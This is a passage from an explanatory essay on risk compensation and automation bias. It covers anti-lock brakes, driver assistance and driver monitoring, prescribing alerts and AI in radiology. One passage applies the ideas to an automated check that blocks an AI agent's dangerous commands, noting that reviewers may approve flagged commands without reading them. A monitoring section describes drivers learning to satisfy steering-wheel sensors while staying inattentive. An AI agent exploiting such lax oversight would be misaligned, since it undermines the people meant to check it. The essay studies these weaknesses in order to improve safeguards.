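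Wilde's theory predicts an unchanged accident rate, but an unchanged rate doesn't establish that risk stayed the same. Evans notes in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* that the two groups in Munich had different types of crashes. The crashes that the brakes seemed to cause were less severe than those they seemed to prevent, so total harm probably fell. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest reduction in accidents. And taxi drivers have a stronger motive than most people to use better brakes to drive faster, because they spend all day on the road and may earn more by finishing a trip sooner.

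In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, Sagberg, Fosser and Saetermo (1997) filmed 213 taxis on the way to the airport in Oslo and questioned the drivers when they arrived. Taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without. At 80 km/h, that is about 13 metres closer. They found no difference in speed, possibly because dense traffic kept drivers from choosing their own speed.

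The Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned to their cars, so other differences between them may explain part of the result. Drivers with anti-lock brakes also wore seat belts less often and changed lanes less, but the drivers' backgrounds or other features of the cars could explain those differences. The shorter gaps supported the researchers' hypothesis that people compensate more for a device that helps them avoid a crash than for one that protects them during it.

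### Some crashes fell and others rose

Evans, who worked for General Motors, studied ordinary drivers using seven of the company's models that had no anti-lock brakes in 1991 but had them as standard in 1992. Evans compared police records for the two versions in five US states.

In Texas, for example, cars with the brakes had 579 crashes on wet roads and 3,118 on dry ones. The older version had 1,219 and 4,865. The ratio of wet to dry crashes was therefore 26% lower with the brakes. But that ratio was also about 10% lower for other 1992 cars than for other 1991 cars, partly because newer cars differ from older ones and partly because many 1992 cars reached the road only late in the year. After correcting for this, Evans estimated that the brakes reduced the ratio by 18%. The results for all five states were more modest:

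| Type of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| On a wet road | 10% lower (±3) | Crashes on dry roads |
| Hitting a pedestrian | 22% lower (±11) | All other crashes |
| Rolling over | 39% higher (±16) | All other crashes |
| Hitting the car in front, wet road | 32% lower (±8) | Side impacts |
| Being hit from behind, wet road | 30% higher (±14) | Side impacts |

The figures after ± are one standard error, so the estimate for pedestrians is only about twice its standard error. If the brakes have no effect on dry roads and a fifth of crashes happen on wet ones, a 10% reduction in wet-road crashes would cut all crashes by only about 2%. That is far below the German prediction and too small for the Munich experiment to detect.

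These are ratios, so they can't show which side changed. If the brakes had no effect on wet roads but encouraged people to drive faster on dry ones, and dry crashes rose by 11%, the ratio would also fall by 10%. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, object more broadly to crash records because they leave out every trip that ended safely. Drivers who adapt to a device change which trips end in a crash, so comparing crashes alone can't measure the device's full effect. Side impacts don't solve the problem, because careful drivers avoid more of those too. The objection applies less to the Munich accident comparison, which covered every taxi in two randomly assigned groups, whether or not it crashed.

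Evans also looked for evidence that people drove faster. He asked a few hundred people, mostly at his own talks, whether anti-lock brakes had changed their driving. Many said they sometimes drove faster, and none was confident that they ever drove slower. In Oregon, owners of the cars with anti-lock brakes had 18% more speeding convictions relative to other offences. Evans urged great caution with that figure because the cars were also newer and some of the convictions may have involved a different car.

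### Risk-taking or bad braking?

Misuse of anti-lock brakes may also explain the rise in some crashes. Drivers had learned to pump ordinary brakes on a slippery road, but anti-lock brakes work only if the driver keeps pressing hard. The pedal also vibrates, which can startle a driver into letting go. If misuse is the cause, the problems should occur in emergencies and fade as people learn, whereas if drivers are taking more risks, their ordinary driving should change. The brakes can also change the pattern of crashes even when drivers behave as before. For example, a car that stops quickly is easier to hit from behind.

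The shorter gaps in Oslo and the faster driving in Munich point to risk-taking, because bad emergency braking can't explain either. Vrolix describes similar evidence from a Canadian test with 81 drivers. Drivers who had seen how much control the brakes gave them went faster through a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not. The test took place on a track, though, where speeding has few of its usual consequences.

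The best evidence on misuse comes from a British survey. For *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents*, Broughton and Baughan (2000) sent questionnaires to 80,000 owners of fairly new cars. About 21,000 replied, reporting 1,684 accidents over the previous year. After allowing for age, sex, mileage, types of road and model of car, the researchers estimated that anti-lock brakes reduced accidents by 3%, with a 90% confidence interval from a 12% reduction to a 7% increase.

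That average combined very different results. Men up to 55 had 16% fewer accidents with the brakes, while older men had 10% more and women 18% more. Neither increase was statistically significant. Younger men also knew the most about the brakes. To find out whether this knowledge helped, the researchers asked drivers how the brakes affect steering and stopping distance, and compared those who had the brakes with those who did not.

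Each extra correct answer about steering was associated with about 8% fewer accidents among men with anti-lock brakes, but with almost no difference among men without them. If knowledge were only a sign of a careful driver, it should have been associated with fewer accidents in both groups. Knowledge about stopping distance did follow that pattern, with 13% or 14% fewer accidents per correct answer in both groups. Knowing that the car will still steer therefore probably helps people use the brakes well. However, the estimate is imprecise, and one might have expected the same knowledge to make drivers bolder.

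Misuse doesn't explain everything in the survey either. Men who knew to press hard and keep pressing did no better than men who thought they should brake as usual, perhaps because many people stamp on the pedal in an emergency whatever they believe. Even the best-informed older men seemed to have more accidents with the brakes than without them. Broughton and Baughan suggest that some drivers may not press hard enough or may notice an emergency too late.

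A survey of living owners also can't explain the most troubling US result. Vrolix reports that Farmer and colleagues found General Motors cars with anti-lock brakes were involved in fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in other vehicles. But crashes that killed the cars' own occupants rose by 24%, especially rollovers and crashes where the car left the road. This is the reverse of the pattern Peltzman described, in which occupants become safer while pedestrians face more danger.

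All three explanations could account for those deaths. A driver who trusts the brakes may enter a bend too fast, and one who lets go of a vibrating pedal may run off the road. A driver who uses the brakes correctly may avoid a tree that a skidding car would have hit, then roll over in the field behind it. The fall in pedestrian deaths suggests that drivers often used the brakes well enough to avoid people, so neither widespread misuse nor higher speed can be the whole explanation.

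A later US study by Hertz, which Vrolix also cites, found that only the increase in rollovers remained statistically significant. If drivers' misuse of the brakes caused the earlier increases, they should fade somewhat as drivers gain experience. But that study included cars whose owners had chosen the brakes as an option, so the change may also be due to a different group of drivers.

### When people are likely to compensate

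Hedlund's four conditions for compensation indicate where to look for it, but not how large the effect is. Two versions of an automated check on an AI agent show how these conditions apply to software. One silently blocks dangerous commands, and the other puts a green tick beside each command it approves.

The first condition is whether people notice the measure. A programmer will notice the tick, which makes compensation more likely. The silent check seems less likely to cause it, but people can respond to results without knowing what produced them. Evans gives the example of an inexperienced driver who brakes hard on snow. Without anti-lock brakes, the car may skid and frighten the driver into slowing down next time. With them, the car stays under control and the driver concludes that the speed was fine, even if they have never heard of anti-lock brakes. Similarly, a programmer whose careless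 instructions never cause damage because of a silent check may conclude that the instructions were fine.

The second condition is whether the measure changes the task or how safe the person feels. The tick may make people feel safer from the first day, even if the check behind it is poor. Vrolix describes a theory by the psychologist Dieter Klebelsberg in which safety falls when people's sense of safety rises more than their actual safety. A silent check has less effect on how people feel until they have gone some time without an accident.

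Evidence from airbags, which drivers never feel working unless they crash, is mixed. The Oslo results suggest that drivers compensate less for airbags than for anti-lock brakes. But Vrolix also describes insurance studies in which injury claims rose in some years but not others after carmakers introduced airbags.

The third condition is motive, which depends more on the programmer's work than on the check. Someone with a deadline saves time by giving the agent larger tasks or reading less of what it did. Someone exploring an unfamiliar program may want to read every command, with or without a tick. Bjoernskau adds in *Hypotheses on risk compensation* that a motive is necessary but not sufficient, because people also need a way to act on it.

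That is Hedlund's fourth condition. Whichever version of the check a company uses, it can require a second person to approve any command that changes live data. The programmer then can't skip the approval, but the second person can still see the green tick and approve the command without reading it. Similarly, dense traffic in Oslo may have kept the taxi drivers from speeding, but they could still follow more closely.

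## What do drivers do when the car watches the road for them?

Anti-lock brakes work only when the driver presses the pedal. Newer systems monitor the road with cameras and radar, and differ in how much they leave to the driver. A forward collision warning sounds an alarm, but the driver has to brake. Automatic emergency braking slows or stops the car if the driver doesn't react. Partial automation steers and holds a set speed for miles at a time, but the driver has to keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

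Drivers with a collision warning still do all the driving, so the main concern is that they will go faster or follow more closely. With partial automation, drivers have little to do except watch the road, and the concern is that they will stop paying attention.

### Warnings and everyday driving

Yang, Agarwal and Konana studied how warnings affect ordinary driving. Their data came from onboard sensors in 195,743 cars that one large carmaker sold in 2018 and 2019, according to *Driving Assistance Systems Could Backfire*, an article from Agarwal's business school, Texas McCombs. They compared cars that had warning systems with cars that didn't, adjusting for the cars' other features and the drivers' demographics.

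Cars with blind spot warnings had 9.34% fewer speeding events a day and 6.76% less hard braking. Cars with lane departure and forward collision warnings had 5.34% more speeding and 5.65% more hard braking. Both differences grew over time. With each extra month, drivers with blind spot warnings sped 0.40% less often and drivers with lane departure warnings sped 0.32% more often, which comes to nearly 5% less and nearly 4% more over a year.

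The extra risk-taking appears to cancel only a small part of the warnings' benefit. Yang and colleagues calculated that the added hard braking reduces the warnings' collision benefit by 1.71%, and the added speeding reduces it by 1.66%. Even if the two losses didn't overlap at all, they would total less than 4%, compared with an offset of about 21% in the invented example of a trusted safeguard.

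But the sensors couldn't record where drivers looked, so the estimate leaves out any harm from checking less. A driver with a blind spot light may speed less but no longer look over their shoulder.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Buyers chose their own cars, and someone who pays for collision warnings may do more motorway driving or be in more of a hurry. Age and sex don't capture those differences. The counts are also per day, so someone who drives for longer each day has more chances to speed. Differences between buyers don't explain the monthly trend as easily, because people who like to drive fast presumably do so from the first day.

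Hard braking is also an ambiguous measure, because a driver who brakes hard after a collision warning may be responding as intended. The rise in speeding is better evidence of risk compensation, since no warning is meant to make drivers speed up.

### Fast and slow thinking

Yang and colleagues explain the opposite results with dual process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking (System 1) from slower, deliberate thinking (System 2). Drivers seldom have to respond instantly to a blind spot light, so they have time to think about it and learn. On their account, a driver who has to react immediately to a collision alarm doesn't reflect, learns nothing and compensates for the added protection by taking more risk.

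The sensors recorded only driving, so this explanation of drivers' thinking remains a hypothesis. It also doesn't explain why people drove worse, because if urgent alarms only prevented learning, people would drive as they did before. Risk compensation is needed to explain the increase in speeding, and it doesn't require a theory of fast and slow thinking. Forward collision warnings give drivers a reason to go faster because, unlike blind spot lights, they protect against hitting the car in front, a danger that speed makes worse.

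This simpler explanation doesn't explain why speeding fell among drivers with blind spot warnings. Perhaps they learn from the warning light how often they overlook other cars, or perhaps more careful people buy the system.

Agarwal suggests that carmakers repeat a lane departure warning after the car is back in its lane, when the driver has time to think. To help decide between the explanations, a carmaker could add the repeated warning to a random half of its cars through a software update. If slow thinking matters, those drivers should speed less. If drivers respond only to how protected they feel, the repeated warning should make little difference, because the protection is the same.

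### Emergency braking in crash records

The best current crash data come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and the US government. For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), analysts linked equipment records for 98 million cars from model years 2015 to 2023 with police reports from 16 states. They estimated how much each system reduced the type of crash it should prevent:

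| System | Type of crash | All such crashes | Fatal or serious ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Hitting the vehicle in front | 49.1% fewer | 41.8% fewer |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% fewer (injury crashes) | 10.0% fewer |
| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5.3% fewer | No significant effect |
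| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4.4% fewer | 12% fewer |

Systems that also brake reduced crashes more than systems that only warn. Using an earlier set of PARTS data, Aukema, Berman and colleagues estimated in *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that forward collision warnings alone reduced front-to-rear crashes by 16%, compared with 49% for warnings and automatic emergency braking together. A warning helps only if the driver hears it, understands it and brakes in time.

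A 16% reduction would disappear if drivers got into 19% more dangerous situations of the same kind, and a 49% reduction would disappear if they got into nearly twice as many. A 5% increase in speeding is unlikely to cancel either reduction, although speeding also makes each crash worse.

The PARTS figures already include some changes in behaviour. PARTS had no record of how far people drove, so the analysts used crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind as a stand-in for time spent in traffic:

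$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{(\text{striking crashes}/\text{struck crashes})_{\text{with braking}}}{(\text{striking crashes}/\text{struck crashes})_{\text{without braking}}}$$

Suppose cars without emergency braking hit the vehicle in front 100 times for every 100 times another vehicle hits them, and cars with it do so 51 times. The reduction is then 49%. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, the weather and the speed limit.

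If drivers with emergency braking follow more closely and hit more cars as a result, the top of the fraction rises and the estimated benefit shrinks, as it should. But if they drive more, both kinds of crash rise together and the ratio doesn't show the change. And if their cars brake so sharply that others run into them, the number of crashes in which they are struck rises and the system looks better than it is. PARTS assumes that emergency braking doesn't affect those crashes. Evans found that cars with anti-lock brakes were struck from behind more often on wet roads, which is a reason to check that assumption.

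### Speed and darkness

Emergency braking prevented a smaller share of crashes in the dark and at dawn or dusk than in daylight. It also did worse in bad weather, on curves and on wet roads. Its effect on crashes overall varied with the speed limit, but this wasn't clear for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. PARTS suggests that the reduction in fatal and serious crashes may be smaller partly because the systems can't handle very high speeds or impaired drivers.

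A driver who goes faster or drives more at night because they trust the brakes would bring the system more of the cases it handles worst. PARTS had no data on driving style, so its figures can't show whether people do this. Aukema and colleagues did conclude that the system performed well even when light and weather weren't ideal.

Braking for pedestrians has improved quickly on test tracks. AAA (2025) tested only four vehicles, from model years 2024 and 2025, on a closed course at 25 mph with an adult dummy crossing at a right angle. At night, the cars avoided the dummy in 60% of tests, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests, as WTOP's *Technology in newer cars is making it a lot safer* (2025) reports. The PARTS data, which show a much smaller effect, come from cars that are older on average and from real streets, where people walk out from behind parked vans and drivers may be going much faster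 than 25 mph.

Many drivers don't know about this weakness. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), a review of 59 studies of partial automation, describes a survey of more than 700 people about Tesla's Autopilot. Only 9% knew that it couldn't accurately detect pedestrians at night. People who don't know where a system is weak have no reason to be more careful there.

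### Counting all the behaviour at once

In *AI at the Wheel*, Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) used nine years of Texas records to estimate the effect of driver assistance after people have adapted to it. Carmakers often added these systems to expensive versions of a model before cheaper ones, so the economists could compare versions of the same car before and after the change. The paper's 2024 working version gives the example of the Acura MDX, whose top version got driver assistance in 2015 and whose middle version got it in 2018, while the basic version went without.

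The comparison is fair if the people who bought the top version in 2015 drove much like those who bought it in 2014. That is plausible, since expensive versions also come with many comforts unrelated to safety. The economists did not divide accidents by miles driven, because people may drive more when the car helps them. Their estimate therefore includes the effect of extra driving, which the PARTS method leaves out.

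Maheshri and colleagues found that driver assistance reduced a motorist's risk of any accident by 11% to 14%, and the risk of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. In the working version of their paper, the reduction in all accidents was over 50%, so the estimate evidently depends a good deal on the analysis. The published reduction doesn't conflict with the 49% figure from PARTS, because it covers accidents of every kind, including many that emergency braking can't prevent.

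Both versions found that the systems make people safer overall, contrary to Wilde's idea that drivers restore their old level of risk. But a net benefit can't show how much of the original gain was lost because drivers took more risk. A 12% reduction could be the technology's full effect, or what remains of a 20% reduction after riskier driving cancelled two fifths of it.

### Cruise control and speeding

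Adaptive cruise control holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. For *Speeding behavior while using adaptive cruise control and lane centering*, Sam Monfort of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, and colleagues lent 40 drivers from the Boston area a Volvo or a Range Rover for about four weeks. The drivers' likelihood of speeding was 77% without adaptive cruise control and 95% with it. Adding lane centring, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane, raised the likelihood only to 96%, so the cruise control seems to account for nearly all of the difference.

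According to IIHS's *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed*, many people choose a speed above the limit when they "set and forget" adaptive cruise control. This can raise speeds even if drivers feel no safer, because a car set to five miles an hour over the limit stays there, while a driver using the pedal drifts above and below the limit. However, Tina Bellon of Reuters reports that drivers chose higher speeds because they thought the system made them safer, which would be risk compensation. Some drivers may also turn the system on because they already plan to go fast.

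Monfort and colleagues calculated that the higher speeds would raise the risk of a fatal crash by 10%. Bellon notes that this figure comes from a statistical analysis, not from real crashes. The researchers said it was still unclear whether the system's quicker braking could make up for the extra speed.

IIHS (2024) reports that adaptive cruise control is associated with longer following distances, less tailgating and fewer lane changes. Taxi drivers in Oslo followed more closely when they had anti-lock brakes, but they controlled the gap themselves. Adaptive cruise control keeps the gap while the driver chooses the speed, so extra risk-taking is most likely to appear as faster driving.

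Insurance data on this question are inconclusive. BMWs and Minis with collision warnings and emergency braking had 13% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. Adaptive cruise control brought no additional benefit in Nissans.

### Attention over a month

Partial automation combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent 29 volunteers a Volvo S90 with such a system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks each. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) analyses the volunteers in groups of 10, 10 and 9, because the cars' software changed twice during the three-year study.

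All three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The first two groups were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The third was distracted from the start, for more than 30% of the time Pilot Assist was on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

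The third group had the newest software, including updated attention reminders, but it didn't do best. The researchers had also changed how they recruited people, and this group consisted of frequent highway drivers. Reagan and colleagues suggest that people who spend a lot of time on roads where the system works well may become distracted sooner. With so few drivers and two changes at once, the trial can't show whether the new reminders helped.

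It also doesn't show how much distraction Pilot Assist adds to a whole trip. Drivers who want to answer a message may switch the system on first. They are relying on it, but they would otherwise have answered some of those messages while driving by hand, which is more dangerous. The growth in distraction among the first two groups is harder to explain this way, unless they also learned to save more of their messages for Pilot Assist.

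Drivers describe similar changes. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) interviewed 60 drivers in Australia for *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* and found that over-reliance and complacency were common. Drivers also talked about accepting different risks, engaging less with driving and losing skill. Interviews like these can help identify changes but not measure their size.

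### Evidence that drivers stay alert

Some experiments found no harmful adaptation. *Driver Adaptation to Vehicle Automation* describes an experiment in which people drove in a simulator over four sessions. One group had adaptive cruise control in which cars communicate with each other, one had lane keeping, one had both, and a control group had neither. The researchers compared how people responded to sudden emergencies early on and after more experience.

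Adaptation didn't impair those responses, and the systems let people direct more of their attention to the road ahead. Help therefore doesn't always lead to neglect, because drivers can use the freed attention for driving. The conclusion applies to systems that control either speed or steering, which leave the driver with more to do than partial automation does. Four sessions in a simulator may also be too few to build the kind of trust that drivers developed over a month in the Volvo.

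The evidence in the Department for Transport review is mixed. Most studies found that people paid less attention with partial automation than when driving by hand. They looked away from the road more, checked their mirrors less and anticipated fewer hazards. But in one study, Tesla owners watched the road 89% of the time with Autopilot on. Most studies of mental workload found little or no difference, though some found an increase and others a decrease.

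Experience may explain part of the disagreement. The studies that found drivers as engaged as in ordinary driving all tested first-time users on real roads. In a longer study by Dunn and colleagues, drivers used to partial automation were nearly twice as likely to do something else while it was on as when they drove by hand. Less experienced drivers tended to do fewer other things with it on. Experienced users may differ from beginners in other ways, but in the first two Volvo groups, the same people showed a similar change over time.

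A short daytime test can also fail to show that partial automation makes drivers sleepier. A Dutch study with 16 people and ten-minute drives found no difference in sleepiness. Studies with longer drives and more people did find an increase, although in a Swedish study it occurred mainly at night.

Experience can also make people more cautious. Walker and colleagues found that after driving a partially automated car on real roads, people trusted it less to handle rain, darkness or a deer in the road, even though they hadn't faced all of these. In Japanese simulator studies, trust fell after the system failed but tended to recover once it had worked without errors for a while. A driver who has just had a scare may therefore be a good backup at first but gradually become a worse one.

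### Does partial automation prevent crashes?

If partial automation drives well, it might prevent crashes even when people pay less attention. IIHS and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, looked for this benefit in insurance data for BMW and Nissan cars. Emergency braking with collision warnings reduced claims, but adding partial automation did not reduce them significantly further.

Insurance claims don't record the type of road, so many minor town collisions could hide a benefit on motorways. To address this, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used police reports from 17 US states. The Nissan Rogue seemed to do better with each added system. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance systems, the rate of front-to-rear crashes was 49% lower with warnings and emergency braking, 54% lower with adaptive cruise control as well, and 62% lower with Nissan's partial automation, ProPILOT Assist.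 The rate of lane departure crashes was 44% lower with ProPILOT Assist and lane departure prevention.

Cicchino then compared fast roads, where people are most likely to use ProPILOT Assist, with slow ones, where it is of little use. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only when the car is following another vehicle. But the apparent benefit was the same on both kinds of road. A system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about these cars or their drivers probably explained the apparent benefit.

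Better headlights may partly explain the difference in crash rates. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them, and the difference was largest in the dark. Earlier IIHS research had found that headlights of that standard reduce single-vehicle night crashes by about 15% compared with poor ones. For BMWs, Cicchino could test only lane departure crashes, and partial automation had no significant effect on them on either kind of road.

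The president of IIHS concluded that partial automation is a convenience, like heated seats, and not a safety technology. But the finding is about cars that are five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. It also isn't evidence that partial automation causes crashes. If the system prevents some crashes and inattention causes about as many, the records would look the same as if it had no effect. Most people also use it only occasionally, so even a sizeable benefit or harm while it is on would be hard to see in a car's whole crash record.

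### Why easy roads flatter automation

Drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they often choose easy roads, so counting only the miles driven with it on isn't necessarily a better approach.

In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles on other roads, with or without automation. Drivers cover 90% of their automated miles on motorways, but only 30% of their manual miles. The crash rate is then 1.3 per million automated miles and 3.1 per million manual miles. Automation seems to reduce the crash rate by 58%, although it doesn't change the rate on either type of road.

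Automation could even make driving more dangerous and still look safer than manual driving. If it made driving 50% more dangerous on every road, its crash rate would rise to 1.95 per million miles, still 37% below the manual rate.

Comparing only motorway miles would remove much, but not all, of this bias. The Department for Transport review describes an on-road study where people trusted partial automation more on motorways with few lanes, light traffic and few junctions. In an Australian study, drivers distrusted the system in rain and took over. Trust was also lower for merging. So even on a single motorway, the person may drive through storms and busy junctions while the system drives the straight, dry stretches. A careless analyst may also count a crash as manual if the driver took over a second before the collision.

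Cicchino avoided this by comparing cars that had the system with cars that didn't, whether or not it was on. This removes the bias that comes from drivers choosing when to use the system, but the two groups still differ in who buys the cars and in other features, such as headlights. It also makes any effect look smaller, because the system is off for most of the miles driven.

However, another study in the review, by Kim and colleagues, found that some people used partial automation in rain and fog and on residential streets, where its designers didn't intend it to be used. Unintended use, which included using a phone, played a part in nearly 60% of the safety-critical events they studied. To tell how much it raises the risk, we would also need to know how common it is when nothing goes wrong.

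### What driver monitoring changes

A driver monitoring system checks whether the driver can still act as a backup. Many cars have done this with a sensor in the steering wheel. If the driver doesn't apply a little turning force every so often, the car shows a reminder, then sounds alarms.

The second IIHS and AgeLab trial shows how people adapt to such reminders. Fourteen drivers who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. About half came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers responded too slowly in 72 cases, and the warnings escalated. In 16 of those, the warnings ran through the whole sequence and the car locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the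 trip. One driver had 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26%, while the rate of escalations fell by 64%. Around the time of each reminder, drivers looked away from the road more, did other things more, and more often had both hands off the wheel. They had learned how long they could wait and how to stop the alarm, and once it stopped, they took their hands off again sooner than before. The fall in escalations alone would therefore give the false impression that drivers had become much more attentive.

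The reminders changed behaviour by teaching drivers to nudge the wheel. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure. Several short lapses may be less dangerous than one long one, since the odds of a crash rise the longer attention wanders. But if the lapses are frequent enough, the moments of attention between them may not help much. The trial had no group without reminders, so it can't show how drivers would have behaved if the car had never interrupted them.

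Cameras that track the eyes and head come closer to measuring attention. Several studies in the Department for Transport review recommend them, and one notes that steering wheel sensors have had limited success. One research team suggested tracking brain responses, but that would require electrodes on the driver's scalp. These are mostly recommendations based on studies of inattention, which show why a better monitor is needed but not that cameras reduce crashes. Drivers may adapt to a camera too, by facing the road while thinking about something else.

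Even an attentive driver can fail as a backup if they don't know the car has stopped steering. In the Australian study, some drivers thought the automation was still on after it had switched off. Another study found that people could turn it off accidentally by bumping a control or moving the wheel slightly. A monitor that tracks only the driver's face won't detect this mistake, so the car also has to show clearly whether it is steering.

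Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel may also help by making them feel responsible for the car. In a French simulator study, people with their hands on the wheel felt this responsibility, while those driving hands-free felt more like passengers. The hands-free drivers also responded later and strayed further into other lanes. But 38% of the hands-on group didn't know that the system would switch itself off in situations it couldn't handle, so a driver holding the wheel may still not be ready to steer.

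A car that monitors its driver can also adjust how it drives. Hwang and colleagues found in a simulator that distracting sounds delayed people's takeovers, and they recommend that the car slow down or change lanes when the driver's performance declines. This would reduce the danger while the driver is less able to take over, without relying on an alarm to restore their attention. But drivers could also relax more if they come to expect the car to do this whenever they look away.

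## Do clinicians check less, or accept sicker patients, when software is watching?

Hospital staff can respond to a safeguard in the same two ways as drivers. A doctor who trusts a prescribing alert may check prescriptions less carefully, and staff who trust a patient monitor may keep sicker people on an ordinary ward. Many experiments have tested whether clinicians check less, but very few studies have examined whether they accept sicker patients. Most of the useful data on the second question come from research with a different purpose.

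### Prescribing alerts that are right or wrong

Prescribing software can warn a doctor that a drug is dangerous for a particular patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested what happens when these warnings are wrong in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They asked 120 students in the last two years of medical degrees in Australia to prescribe for nine invented patients. One of the drugs listed for each patient was clearly unsafe for them.

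For three patients, the alerts were correct. For another three, the software gave no warning about the unsafe drug and a false warning about a safe one. For the remaining three there were no alerts, and the students knew this. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, so they should always check the drug reference built into the system. In the simplest scenarios, with only three drugs to prescribe, the results were:

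| Alerts | Students who missed the unsafe drug | Students who wrongly left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 3.3% |
| Correct | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Faulty | 79.2% | 69.2% |

Lyell and colleagues report that correct alerts reduced missed errors by 38.3% and faulty alerts increased them by 33.3%. These figures are percentage points. The relative changes are an 84% reduction and a 73% increase.

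Because the gain and the loss are similar in size, alerts don't have to be very accurate to help. Suppose the software warns about a share $p$ of unsafe drugs, and students behave as they did in the experiment. They do exactly as well as they would without alerts when

$$7.5p + 79.2(1-p) = 45.8$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.47. Software that catches more than about 47% of errors therefore reduces the number that get through. In more complex scenarios, with eight drugs, the break-even point was about 41%.

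Checking less does little harm well above that point. With software that catches 90% of errors, students would miss 14.7% of all errors, compared with 11.3% if they still checked as carefully as they did without alerts. Checking less therefore removes about 10% of the expected benefit. With software that catches only 60% of errors, it removes 58%.

These figures assume that people check just as much whether the software is good or poor. The alert software the students used was faulty half the time, and people might trust better software more. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were worse at noticing failures when the automation was highly accurate. But even if people missed every error that the software missed, the break-even point would rise only to about 59%.

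The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which led most students to withhold a drug the patient needed. False alarms may also explain part of the rise in missed errors, because a student who has just dealt with a warning about one drug may stop looking for a problem with another. The experiment can't separate the two effects, because every faulty scenario combined a false alarm with an error the software missed. Software that only failed to give a warning might do less damage.

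A simulation with students can't show how often any of this happens in hospitals. No one could be harmed, every list contained a serious error, and only seven of the students had any training in electronic prescribing. Experienced doctors know more drugs by heart, but they are busier and have had years to get used to alerts. Hospitals also have pharmacists and nurses who may catch a mistake later.

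Real software can perform badly without its users knowing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an independent test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had started using the model before anyone outside the company that made it evaluated it. Across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The 47% break-even point doesn't apply to sepsis, and staff may not have trusted a model with so many false alarms much. But a hospital that doesn't know how many cases its software misses can't tell whether it is above or below its own break-even point.

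### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Qualified doctors also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings they saw came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

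Radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% correctly, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

Those figures compare the radiologists' ratings when the suggestions were right with their ratings when the suggestions were wrong. The radiologists rated every scan with a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have misjudged alone, or calculate a break-even point from the results. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is a far higher error rate than that of clinical systems.

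Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers each checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulging blood vessels in the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers rated the scan completely clear 63% of the time without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time either way. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, readers followed deliberately wrong advice on mammograms in about a third of cases. The effect seems to vary a lot with the task and the people.

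### Cancers that the software misses

A radiologist can look at a spot that software has wrongly marked and disagree, but when the software misses a cancer, there is no mark to question. Taib, Partridge and colleagues studied this in *Automation bias in action* with ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience.

The readers looked at 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, while cameras tracked their eyes. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the set included 14 cancer cases that the AI missed. The median reader caught 71% of these alone but only 39% with the AI. In the harm formula, these percentages are the backup's catch rate on hazards that the safeguard has already missed. The share of these cancers that the reader also missed roughly doubled,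 from 29% to 61%.

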